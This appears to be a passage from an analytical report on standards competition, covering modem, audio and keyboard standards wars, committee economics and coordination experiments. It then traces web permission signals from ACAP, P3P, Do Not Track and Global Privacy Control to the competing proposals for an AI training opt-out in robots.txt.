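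The split ended when both camps moved to V.90, a common standard that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, settled on in February 1998 and ratified that September. Augereau and her colleagues only speculate that the providers' wish to differ kept the market from settling by itself. Greenstein and Rysman's later *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading for 56K, and examines how market events and the ITU's negotiations influenced each other. The case is still the best evidence from a real market that companies can prefer a split even when users want a single standard. A shop might likewise choose a checkout protocol because few of its competitors could be reached through it.

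Quadraphonic sound, which used four speakers instead of two, fared worse. In the early 1970s CBS backed a record format called SQ, RCA backed CD-4, and Sansui, a Japanese company, backed QS. SQ and QS combined four channels into two, and a decoder separated them imperfectly. CD-4 kept the channels apart but needed a special pickup cartridge. A buyer had to pay for two more speakers and a decoder and guess which record companies would last. The companies gave up on all three formats before the end of the decade.

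Economists treat quadraphonic sound as a case of competing networks that destroyed each other's market. Customers who put off buying surely did some of the damage, but the formats also had technical faults, and many people had no room for four speakers. The clearest difference from video is that music lovers could stay with stereo, which worked well, while anyone who wanted to record television in 1978 had to pick a cassette format. Agent checkout resembles quadraphonic sound in this respect, since a shopper who finds the protocols confusing can keep using the shop's website.

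### The QWERTY dispute

In none of these five cases did a clearly worse standard defeat a better one. Economists usually give the typewriter keyboard as an example of that happening. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the layout became dominant through accidents of timing. Christopher Sholes and his partners rearranged the keys in the early 1870s to stop the typebars from jamming. As late as 1880, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon offered designs that couldn't jam, some of them with a more sensible layout. Touch typing then arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors had adapted it to the Remington machine, which used QWERTY.

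David names three conditions that turned this small lead into lock-in. First, the parts of the system depended on each other, because a typist's skill was worth most on the matching keyboard. Second, costs fell with scale, since each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices and each new machine made the skill more attractive to typists. Third, typists' investment was hard to reverse because they could not easily relearn, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. Manufacturers therefore adapted to typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

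His claim that the market had settled on "the wrong system" rested largely on US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which seemed to show that retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They found a copy of the Navy report in the files of a group that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 given more QWERTY training gained only 28%. But the Navy had compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Nobody recorded how the Navy had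 chosen the QWERTY typists. According to a later researcher, Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further and argue that QWERTY was an efficient design when it appeared. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the evidence, and without a reliable measure of Dvorak's advantage, QWERTY is not proof that markets pick bad standards. Their criticism does not undermine David's account of why the layout stayed in place, which requires only that retraining be costly. That account also suggests where lock-in could arise for agent protocols. Software is more like the typewriter makers, who could switch cheaply, than like the typists. Agreements between companies, such as a bank's acceptance of one form of payment proof, are probably harder to change.

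### What commercial stakes do to a standards body

The ITU ended the modem war within about a year and a half of the first sales. Committees are often slower, and *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measures how much slower they get when money is involved. Such studies are difficult because delay can be useful, since a technology may improve in the meantime. In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a proposal, the proposals get better over time, and the sponsor of the best one can offer the others concessions for their votes. The committee waits too long only if members both gain privately from having their own design chosen and cannot compensate the losers efficiently through concessions. Concessions often are inefficient, because standards bodies usually allow technical compromises and promises about patent licences but discourage cash payments.

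Simcoe tested whether commercial stakes slow standard setting, using IETF documents from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became commercial. He measured the stakes by the share of a working group's participants who came from the private sector, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Some topics take longer for reasons unrelated to money, so he compared the RFCs that the IETF publishes as standards with those it publishes only as information. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that endorses nothing. He measured how much more the standards slowed down than the informational documents did as commercial participation rose.

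Each percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation grew by 30 points over the 1990s, which added 234 days, or about eight months, for a typical standard. The effect was larger for protocols near the top of the stack, closest to the applications people use, where nearly all agent protocols belong. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in a compromise. The comparison between standards and informational documents would be misleading if commercial groups took on harder standards but not harder informational documents. Eight months is a long time for agent protocols, since the contest over MCP and A2A has run only since late 2024.

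A company that expects such a delay can look for another committee. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in 2006, treating a standards body as a certifier that studies a technology and tells users whether it is good enough. In their model, a company wants users to adopt its technology, so it picks the friendliest body whose approval will still convince them.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a new protocol's value to users is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and +3. The average is −1, so nobody adopts it without some assurance. A body that approves anything with a value above c leaves users expecting an average of

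```
(c + 3) / 2
```

which is at least zero when c is −3 or higher. A strict body that sides with users would set c at 0 and approve the protocol with probability 3/8. The sponsor instead goes to a body that sets c at −3, which approves it with probability 6/8. Users go along, but on average they gain nothing. If the range were −3 to +5, users would adopt the protocol without any certificate. If it were −7 to +1, no body with c below −1 would convince them, so the sponsor would have to accept one that approved only a quarter of such proposals. Sponsors with weaker designs therefore need stricter bodies.

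In 2007, Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao compared the rules of standards bodies and found that those more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts. The model is a reason to check which body approved an agent protocol. Approval by a foundation whose paying members include the sponsor can be enough for developers who already like the design, but it is weak evidence that the design suits anyone else.

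Simcoe points out that this kind of shopping may reduce conflict inside committees, because companies with rival technologies join different ones. He thought it mattered little for his own results, because the IETF had almost no competitors for internet infrastructure in the period he studied. Several bodies could host agent protocols, so a dispute that would have delayed a standard in the 1990s may instead produce two specifications at two bodies.

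### Coordination in the laboratory

Laboratory games remove the patents, marketing and lawyers and leave only the problem of matching other people's choices. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play a game for ten rounds. In each round every player picked a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

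```
0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)
```

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. It is an equilibrium for everyone to pick the same number, whichever number that is, and all players agree that 7 is the best one. But a player who picks 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else picks 1.

In the first round, 33 of the 107 players chose 7 and only two chose 1. By the tenth round, 77 were choosing 1. Players who had chosen above the lowest number protected themselves by choosing lower in the next round, which lowered everyone's expectations again. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) likewise attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another and their adaptation over time. When the game was played repeatedly in pairs, most pairs worked their way up to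 7.

The payoff in this game depends on the least committed player, and most protocol choices are less demanding than that. MCP is useful to a developer even if a thousand others ignore it. Payments are closer to the game, because proof that a user authorised a payment is useless unless the agent, the shop and the bank all accept it. A few large companies could agree on such a proof much as the pairs did, but a large open group would struggle.

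Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reported much more encouraging results in 2009 from a game about two competing platforms. Heggedal and Helland (2014) reran it with the original software and instructions in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. Each market has four players, two of each type, like buyers and sellers. A player does better on a platform with more players of the opposite type and fewer of the same type. In one version, each player earns 9 points a round after fees if all four use platform A, and 7 if all four use platform B. For the first five rounds the players could use only one platform, often the worse one, and for the next ten they chose freely.

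Hossain and Morgan ran 60 such contests, and the players never got stuck on the inferior platform. They write that the market "always manages to solve the QWERTY problem", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland got nearly the same result with 48 Norwegian students.

They then changed one payoff for another 60. A player on platform B with both players of the opposite type, but without the other player of their own type, now earned 19 points instead of 8. No group could stay in that position, because the other player of the same type would do better by joining, so in theory the change should have made no difference. But the better platform's share fell below 30% in markets that had started on the worse one. The players did not settle on the worse platform either. Across the markets with raised payoffs, 27% of choices changed from one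 round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs.

The 19 points are the laboratory equivalent of the gain from being the only X2 provider in town. The chance of such a gain was enough to pull players away from the common platform, even though they could seldom hold on to it. Unlike Hossain and Morgan, Heggedal and Helland also found that an early monopoly for the worse platform made players less likely to choose the better one later, by about ten percentage points, although the evidence is weaker under the original payoffs.

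Differences in taste also matter. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that when the more efficient platform was better for everybody, markets tipped to it even where theory allowed both to survive. When the platforms were equally good but suited different users, both stayed in use.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model of how companies decide whether to leave an old standard. Followers behaved much as the model predicts, joining once someone else had moved, but players were more reluctant to move first than it predicts. A single large company that commits early to a new preference signal or payment protocol could therefore matter more than the models imply.

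### Language models as players

Copies of one AI model might seem likely to coordinate more easily than people, because they were trained on the same data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested this with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each copy decided whether to join an activity at a price p. It had a private value θ for joining, from 0 to 49, and gained

```
θ + β·N − p
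```

where N is the number who join and β is the strength of the network effect, either 0.25 or 0.75. Copies join if their θ is at least p − βN, so N is roughly 50 − p + βN. Solving for N gives

```
N = (50 − p) / (1 − β)
```

With β at 0.25 and a price of 19.99, 40 copies should join if everyone expects 40 to join. The copy with θ = 10 then gains 10 + (0.25 × 40) − 19.99, or one cent, and the copy with θ = 9 stays out.

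The researchers asked each copy to predict how many would join and compared the predictions with this benchmark. The predictions were too low at low prices and too high at high ones, and they varied between copies. The table gives the typical error, in participants, for copies shown no past rounds, a short history, or a long one.

| What the copies saw | Weak network effect | Strong network effect |
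|---|---|---|
| No history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising prices, short → long history | 6.2 → 2.2 | 11.1 → 5.2 |
| Falling prices, short → long history | 9.0 → 2.5 | 17.2 → 5.0 |
| Prices swinging ever less, short → long history | 15.9 → 6.5 | 18.7 → 13.9 |
| Prices swinging ever more, short → long history | 17.2 → 4.3 | 18.7 → 9.1 |

Errors are larger under a strong network effect partly because the same price change moves participation more. A price cut of 1 brings in about 1.3 more participants when β is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.75. A model that counts the people the lower price attracts, but not the others they attract in turn, will fall much further short when β is 0.75. That would explain the low guesses at low prices, but not the high guesses at high ones.

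In a companion paper, *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, Liu, Dou and Li (2025) report that agents under strong network effects kept overestimating participation even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Showing them past rounds in random order prevented convergence altogether.

These experiments can't show whether groups of agents would tip to a bad protocol, because the copies never chose between two standards and the game has essentially one equilibrium at each price. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and stronger models may reason further. For now, people at companies decide which protocols a product supports. The results will matter more if agents start choosing for themselves which protocol to try in the middle of a task. A developer who decides what an agent remembers about earlier exchanges would then also influence which protocol it expects others to use.

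### Conditions for convergence and for lasting splits

The reward for using a different standard from everyone else is the condition with the best support, because evidence from a real market and a controlled experiment agrees on it. When nobody gains from being alone on a standard, groups quickly find the better one, even after a bad start. If somebody does gain, the group can fail to settle on a standard even though all its members would earn more by sharing one. To predict the outcome for an agent protocol, it helps to ask what a shop or an AI company would gain if its competitors used a different one. Companies whose agents call the same weather service gain very little, while companies that each want to be the place where people shop may gain a lot.

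Convergence is also more likely when few parties have to agree, as with the browser makers and the pairs of students, and when one candidate already works. TCP/IP had both government funding and users, while OSI had the purchasing rule, which did not make up for having few users. A formal body can still settle a war that neither side is winning, as happened with V.90, but it is less clear that a committee could move companies off a protocol that had already won.

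Users with different needs can keep two standards alive indefinitely, and the laboratory evidence for this is fairly direct. But when people have a comfortable alternative, they can wait, and if enough of them do, every new standard can fail, as all three quadraphonic formats did.

The histories probably understate how common lasting splits are, because historians prefer to write about wars with a winner. The only live split among these five cases lasted less than two years. Game consoles, however, have stayed incompatible for decades. Their makers earn money from exclusive games, and customers put up with the incompatibility.

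## Earlier permission signals on the web

A company may lose nothing by ignoring a request to limit its use of content or data, unlike one that picks the wrong format. Publishers, privacy researchers and browser makers ran into this problem with four signals that predate the AI ones. Publishers used ACAP to set terms for search engines, and websites used P3P to declare how they handled personal data. Browsers send Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control for their users. ACAP, P3P and Do Not Track failed. Global Privacy Control has had more success, and ignoring it is illegal in several US states.

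### ACAP and the search engines

In September 2006, newspaper and publishing groups, most of them European, began work on the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). They objected to Google showing their headlines, summaries and photos without permission, and robots.txt offered them little beyond blocking the crawler. ACAP added commands to robots.txt that let a site state separately whether a search engine could fetch, index, store and display a page. A site could also limit the display to a short extract or set an expiry date for the permission.

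The publishers launched ACAP in New York in November 2007 after testing it with Exalead, a French search engine, but none of the large search engines had agreed to read it. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *News Web Sites Seek More Search Control* (2007), the organisers wanted to sign up websites first and expected search engines to follow once enough had joined. But each site that adopted ACAP added to the restrictions Google would have to obey.

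Google replied that it had to serve millions of websites, not one community. In March 2008 its head of European media partnerships said robots.txt was good enough for most publishers, as *Google rejects adoption of ACAP standard* reports, and another manager later complained of major technical problems. ACAP's chairman, Gavin O'Reilly, answered that the publishers had redesigned ACAP around robots.txt at Google's request and were still waiting to hear what problems remained. Search Engine Land's *ACAP Launches, Robots.txt 2.0 For Blocking Search Engines?* gives a simpler explanation, that no search engine wanted to let publishers control the standard.

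In 2009 the publishers counted more than 800 sites in 43 countries that used ACAP (World Association of Newspapers' *Online Publishing Debate Underpins Need for ACAP*), but support was thin even among newspapers. Oliver (2008), in *Most UK online newspaper publishers not using ACAP*, asked Britain's leading newspaper groups whether they had quietly adopted it, and all those she contacted, including the Guardian and the Telegraph, said they had not. A publisher gained nothing from commands that Google didn't read, and one that blocked Google in protest would have lost the readers Google sent. O'Reilly described ACAP as a format that search engines could comply with "or not, as the case may be", in a speech quoted in *WAN chairman 'perplexed' by Yahoo, Google and MSN refusal*.

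### P3P and the made-up policies

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) worked in the opposite direction. A website declared in code what it did with visitors' data, and the visitor's browser used that declaration to accept or block the site's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The W3C began work on P3P in 1997, when Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, were pressing companies about online privacy. By the time P3P became a W3C Recommendation in April 2002, that pressure had faded and most companies had lost interest.

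Microsoft gave websites one reason to adopt the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). By default, Internet Explorer 6 rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they came with a "compact policy", a string of three- and four-letter codes. Many sites therefore posted codes so that the browser would accept their cookies.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) reports an automated check of compact policies from 33,139 websites for codes that don't exist, required codes that are missing, and codes that contradict each other. It found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Of the 100 most visited US websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's compact policy consisted of the made-up code AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's had been HONK. Internet Explorer's default filter checked only for certain unacceptable combinations of codes, so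 made-up codes passed, and about 98% of the invalid policies got their cookies through.

Some of the errors were unintentional. A Microsoft support page recommended an invalid policy as a fix for a technical problem, and 2,756 sites in the sample had copied it. The sample was also not random. Six domains hosting many sites accounted for about 40% of the invalid policies, and counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. Error-free policies can also be untrue. The researchers checked 30 sites that used an error-free policy recommended on a blog. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the others had one that matched the codes.

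In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, and Leon and colleagues thought the FTC could treat a false one as deception. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Cranor (2013) found no public enforcement action over P3P as of June 2012 and concluded that the lack of outside enforcement had made the standard useless. Cranor helped design P3P, so she had some reason to blame enforcement instead of the design. The software was partly at fault, since Internet Explorer could have rejected malformed codes, but stricter checks would have pushed companies to write valid codes without ensuring that the codes were true.

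### Do Not Track

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009. The browser adds one line to each request it sends:

```
DNT: 1     # the user does not want to be tracked
DNT: 0     # the user accepts tracking
```

If a browser's request has no Do Not Track header, the user has not expressed a preference. Mozilla and Microsoft built the Do Not Track setting into their browsers in 2011, and that year the W3C formed a working group to standardise it. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the header, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

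The group struggled to agree on what tracking was. Suppose a reader looks at running shoes in an online shop and then opens a news site, and one advertising network has trackers on both. Privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to stop the network from linking the two visits. Much of the advertising industry wanted it to stop only shoe advertisements targeted at the reader, so the network could keep recording both visits for purposes such as market research. The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), set out practices that a site could claim to follow, though no site had to make that claim.

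In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised at the White House that its members would respect the Do Not Track browser setting when users chose it. Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT: 1 by default. In October the alliance said its members did not have to honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on. One editor of the Do Not Track specification wrote a change to Apache, a widely used web server, that discarded the signal if it came from Internet Explorer 10.

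The advertisers reasonably objected that a signal a browser sends for everyone is weak evidence of what any one user wants. They also stood to lose a lot of money. If 5% of users turn the setting on, a network that obeys it loses tracking data on 5% of people. If a browser with 40% of users sends the signal by default, the network loses data on 40%.

Microsoft's decision probably did not cause Do Not Track to fail, however. The company dropped the default in April 2015, and the advertisers did not come back. The alliance had already left the working group in September 2013, the same month as the group's co-chair, Peter Swire. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the W3C's chief executive promised to go on "with renewed momentum" and that Swire doubted the effort would succeed. The specification became a Candidate Recommendation, one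 of the last stages before approval, in August 2015. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 for lack of adoption (Jia (2019)). The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, notes that deployment was insufficient and that there was no sign that browsers, advertisers or others planned to support it.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) dates from 2020, when privacy researchers, a few browser makers and other organisations designed a replacement. The browser again adds one line:

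```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) defines GPC as a person's request that sites not sell or share their personal information with third parties, and adds that the standard should work with laws that make such requests enforceable. GPC has no value that signals consent. Its request covers only selling and sharing, so a site can still record what its own visitors do.

California's privacy law, in force since 2020, gives residents the right to stop a business from selling their data. The state's regulations require businesses to treat a signal from the browser as a valid use of that right, so users do not have to find the opt-out link on every site.

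The first public test was the state's case against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, which agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million to settle. According to the attorney general, Sephora let other companies place trackers on its website in return for advertising and analytics services, which counted as a sale under the law. It told customers that it did not sell their data, did not act on GPC signals, and did not fix the problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on the state's reading of the law.

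A hypothetical retailer earns 50 cents a year from the data of each of a million Californians who send the signal, so it gains $500,000 a year by ignoring them. A $1.2 million penalty would deter it only if its chance of getting caught in a given year exceeded about 42%. But the law allowed up to $2,500 per violation. If each visitor counted as one violation, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion, and a 0.02% chance would be enough. The settlement was closer to the bottom of the possible range, but a company deciding whether to obey can't be sure its own penalty would be as low.

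Enforcement has since spread. *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Compliance Audit*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that California, Colorado and Connecticut ran a joint investigation in September 2025, and that California has required sites since January 2026 to show visitors that they have acted on the signal. *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, more than half of which require or at least recommend that businesses respect such signals.

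Compliance is still patchy. PPC Land's *Explaining GPC* reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Such an audit can observe what a company's trackers do in the browser, but not always whether the company then sells or shares the data, which is what the law restricts. A study quoted in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec*, a request for a technical review of GPC, found that turning the signal on cut one stubborn class of cookies by 30% on average, well short of what users ask for.

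A California law signed in October 2025 will require browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The Markup expects users nationwide to benefit (*Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, 2025). In January 2026 a developer was still only proposing to prototype one such signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), in Chromium, the code Google's Chrome is built on (Czarnecki, *Intent to Prototype*, 2026).

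GPC is not yet a formal standard. The W3C published a new Working Draft in June 2026, and its architecture group began a review in August. P3P became a full Recommendation and Do Not Track reached Candidate Recommendation, both later stages than Working Draft, but GPC has had the most effect on companies.

### Does the law explain the difference?

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
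| Line the browser sends | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| Request | Do not track me across sites | Do not sell or share my data |
| Who decides what obeying means | A W3C group, by consensus | State lawmakers and regulators |
| Browser support | All major browsers by 2018 | Built into a few, such as Firefox and Brave; extensions for others |
| Duty to obey in the US | None | California and several other states |
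| Penalties for ignoring it | None, unless a company had promised to obey | Settlements and fines since 2022 |

Do Not Track had more browser support than GPC, so browser support can't explain GPC's greater success. Having fewer browsers may have helped GPC, because fewer people sent the signal and companies lost little by obeying it. If so, the California law will make GPC harder to enforce in 2027. As more people send the signal, companies will lose more by obeying it, and regulators will need more inspections or larger penalties to keep them complying.

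California had also tried a weaker law on Do Not Track, which since 2014 has required websites to disclose how they respond to the signal, without requiring any particular response. Sites could comply by stating that they ignored it, and many did. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets people use automated means to object to the use of their data, but it names no signal. In 2023 a Berlin court held, in a case against LinkedIn, that a Do Not Track signal could be a valid objection under the GDPR, but the W3C had closed its Do Not Track group four years earlier. These cases, like P3P, suggest that rules that could apply to a signal have little effect until someone enforces them.

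The definition also matters, but comparing Do Not Track with GPC can't separate its effect from that of the legal duty, because the same statutes supplied both for GPC. The Do Not Track group needed the agreement of companies that would lose money under a broad definition of tracking. Disputes over the scope of GPC continue, but a regulator can now settle them without the advertisers' consent. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), California's privacy agency, proposed rules that would expressly recognise GPC, clarify how it applies to profiles without names, and require sites to honour it before loading trackers used to sell or share data. This history fits well with Farrell and Simcoe's case for having a neutral outsider break a committee's deadlock.

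State laws also address the dispute over defaults. Colorado, for example, requires that a signal reflect the user's own choice rather than a mere default setting.

Comparing two signals a decade apart doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because public concern about tracking also grew in between. A cleaner test would compare how the same websites treat GPC from visitors in states that require them to honour it and in states that don't. If they obeyed equally in both, the law would explain less of the compliance. The existing evidence still favours the conclusion that, when obeying a signal is expensive, a specific legal duty with an active enforcer gets some compliance, while voluntary promises, disclosure rules and loosely relevant laws get very little.

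### What the comparison predicts for AI preference signals

An AI company that obeys a "no training" signal gives up data it could have used, much as an advertising network did if it obeyed Do Not Track. That signal's history suggests that a finished specification and millions of sites publishing a signal will not make reluctant companies obey it. ACAP is an even closer match, since its organisers also extended robots.txt and hoped that adoption by publishers would persuade search engines to follow.

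Two problems with earlier signals could easily recur. If a hosting company turned on "no training" for all its customers, AI companies could argue that the signal did not reflect the site owner's choice, as advertisers did when Internet Explorer 10 turned on Do Not Track by default. And if sites admit only crawlers that declare an acceptable purpose, such as search, some operators may declare it falsely, as thousands of sites misstated their privacy practices under P3P. A cryptographic signature can prove which company sent a crawler, but not what the company will do with the pages.

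The analogy is weakest on detection. An investigator can check whether a shop obeys GPC by turning on the signal, opening the site and watching which companies receive data. A publisher can see in its server logs that a crawler fetched a forbidden page, at least if the crawler gives its real name, but not whether the page went into a training set or a search index. Violations of rules about use are therefore likely to be much harder to detect than violations of rules about fetching, and even a strict law could have limited effect on training.

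The legal rights behind these signals also differ. GPC gave people an easier way to use a right that California had already granted them. In the United States, publishers and AI companies are still fighting in court over when training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful, so a publisher's signal may not rest on a settled right. European law provides an opt-out from text and data mining. Where publishers do have a right, they may be able to enforce it more easily than web users can, because a copyright owner can sue over copying without waiting for a regulator, while California's law doesn't let individuals sue a company for ignoring GPC.

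Law is not always necessary. Search engines obeyed robots.txt for decades without any legal duty, and AI companies that need fresh pages every day may do the same. The comparison with Do Not Track applies best to companies that need only one copy, and a state regulator would find it hardest to reach those that collect their copy under a name nobody recognises.

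## The contest over a shared AI training opt-out in robots.txt

AI companies first let websites refuse training in 2023, and each company chose its own name for sites to block in robots.txt. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, that August. Google followed in September with Google-Extended, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. Since then, an IETF working group, the internet services company Cloudflare and an Anthropic engineer have each proposed a single signal to replace the list of names.

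### A name for every company

The names look alike in a robots.txt file but work differently. GPTBot is a crawler that stays away from sites that block it by name. OpenAI fetches pages for ChatGPT's search under a separate name, OAI-SearchBot, so a site can block one and allow the other.

Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Googlebot fetches pages for Google's search index, and Google checks whether the site has blocked Google-Extended before using those pages for its AI model, Gemini. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, which means giving a model pages from the search index to draw on while it answers a question. A site can't use Google-Extended to refuse one and accept the other.

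A list of names only works against crawlers the site's owner has heard of, so it misses new ones until the owner adds them. The owner could instead block every crawler except a few named ones, but that would also shut out any new search engine. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, separates four uses that a site may want to control: training, search indexing, AI answers built from a search index, and page visits a chatbot makes at a user's request. She notes that most fetchers of the last kind ignore robots.txt.

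In October 2026, Gary Illyes of Google, a co-author of the robots.txt standard, was still telling site owners that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). Eight days after Southern's article, Google announced that it would read a statement in robots.txt about the use of content.

### The IETF tries to agree on a vocabulary

The IETF chartered the AIPREF group in early 2025 to define a common vocabulary for AI uses and a way to attach it to content, but not to address enforcement. One early proposal, *Short Usage Strings for AI* (IETF, 2025), included the line `Usage-Pref: tdm=y,ai=n`, which would have allowed text and data mining in general but not for AI.

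The group later adopted two drafts, which means that its participants reached rough consensus to work on them. One covers attachment. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define a Content-Usage line that a server can send with each page or put in robots.txt. The tomato wholesaler from the opening example could write:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
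Content-Usage: train-ai=n                # no training on this site
Content-Usage: /catalogue/ train-ai=y    # except on the catalogue
```

A crawler first uses the Allow and Disallow lines to decide whether it may fetch a page. It then uses the Content-Usage line with the longest matching path to find the owner's preference. The checkout pages have no preference because the crawler should not fetch them. If two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict, the refusal takes precedence, whereas an Allow line takes precedence in a tie with a Disallow line.

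The preference in force when a crawler fetches a page applies to that copy. If a site owner adds `train-ai=n` to robots.txt today, a copy fetched last month keeps its old status until the crawler fetches the page again. The line also applies only to the group it appears in, and a crawler with its own named group ignores the asterisk group. To cover every crawler, an owner with 15 named groups would have to write the line 16 times.

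The other draft defines the vocabulary, which has shrunk. The latest version the group has issued is *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, August 2026).

| Version | Categories |
|---|---|
| IETF, early working copy | Text and data mining; AI training; generative AI training; search; AI inference |
| IETF, July 2025 | Automated processing; AI training; generative AI training; AI use; search |
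| IETF, September 2025 | Automated processing; AI training; generative AI training; search |
| Keller and Thomson, August 2026 | AI model training; search |

In the autumn of 2025 the chairs held a last call, the review in which participants decide whether a document is ready for the steering group, but it did not produce consensus. *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, a list of the group's documents, dates the previous version of the attachment draft to 28 October 2025, so it expired on 1 May 2026. The editors did not replace it until 19 August. The group had planned to send the vocabulary to the steering group that month, but the new attachment draft came with a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus "either in whole or part".

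In August 2026, *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a tracker page from the software vendor Lumar, found no deployments of Content-Usage beyond its authors' own demonstrations.

Much of the disagreement concerned AI answers. Keller and Thomson define training as using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. They define search as selecting pages and sending users to them. Each search result must link to the original, any excerpt must help the user judge whether the page is relevant, and summaries don't count as search.

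Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to store tomatoes, and the chatbot fetches and summarises the wholesaler's advice page. This is not training, because no parameters change, and it is not search, because the output is a summary. Even if the wholesaler wrote `search=n, train-ai=n`, the strongest refusal available, it would have stated no preference about the chatbot's answer.

Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has more or less agreed on how to define training. Defining search took longer and caused more heated discussion, and participants still disagree about the wider category, variously called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and once chaired the IETF.

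### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, launched Content Signals without waiting for the IETF. The launch came in September 2025, the month the AI use category disappeared from the IETF's vocabulary. Content Signals are three yes-or-no statements in robots.txt: search covers building an index and returning links with short excerpts, ai-input covers feeding a page to a model that is answering a question, and ai-train covers training.

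Some customers already let Cloudflare manage their robots.txt files, which covered about 3.8 million domains. Cloudflare added a default line to those files that allowed search and refused training. It left ai-input blank, so those owners expressed no preference about AI answers unless they chose one. Cloudflare also proposed its signals to the IETF that October in the draft *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025).

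That gave Content Signals far more sites than Content-Usage, but adoption by sites had not been enough for ACAP, which no large search engine read. The objection advertisers had raised against Internet Explorer 10 could also be raised against Cloudflare's default, though it is weaker here because site owners had asked Cloudflare to manage the file.

### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, submitted a ten-page draft to the IETF. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group, but the User-Agent line names a use of content where it would normally name a crawler:

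```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls this name a policy token. The group allows training on the press kit and disallows it on the rest of the site. As usual in robots.txt, the longest matching path takes precedence, and Kelley borrows AIPREF's definition of training. The token resembles Google-Extended, which also uses the form of a crawler's name to state how content may be used, but any company can read the new token.

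The design takes advantage of software that crawlers already have. A robots.txt parser answers the question of whether a crawler with a given name may fetch a given path. A company can ask the same software about training by giving it a different name:

```
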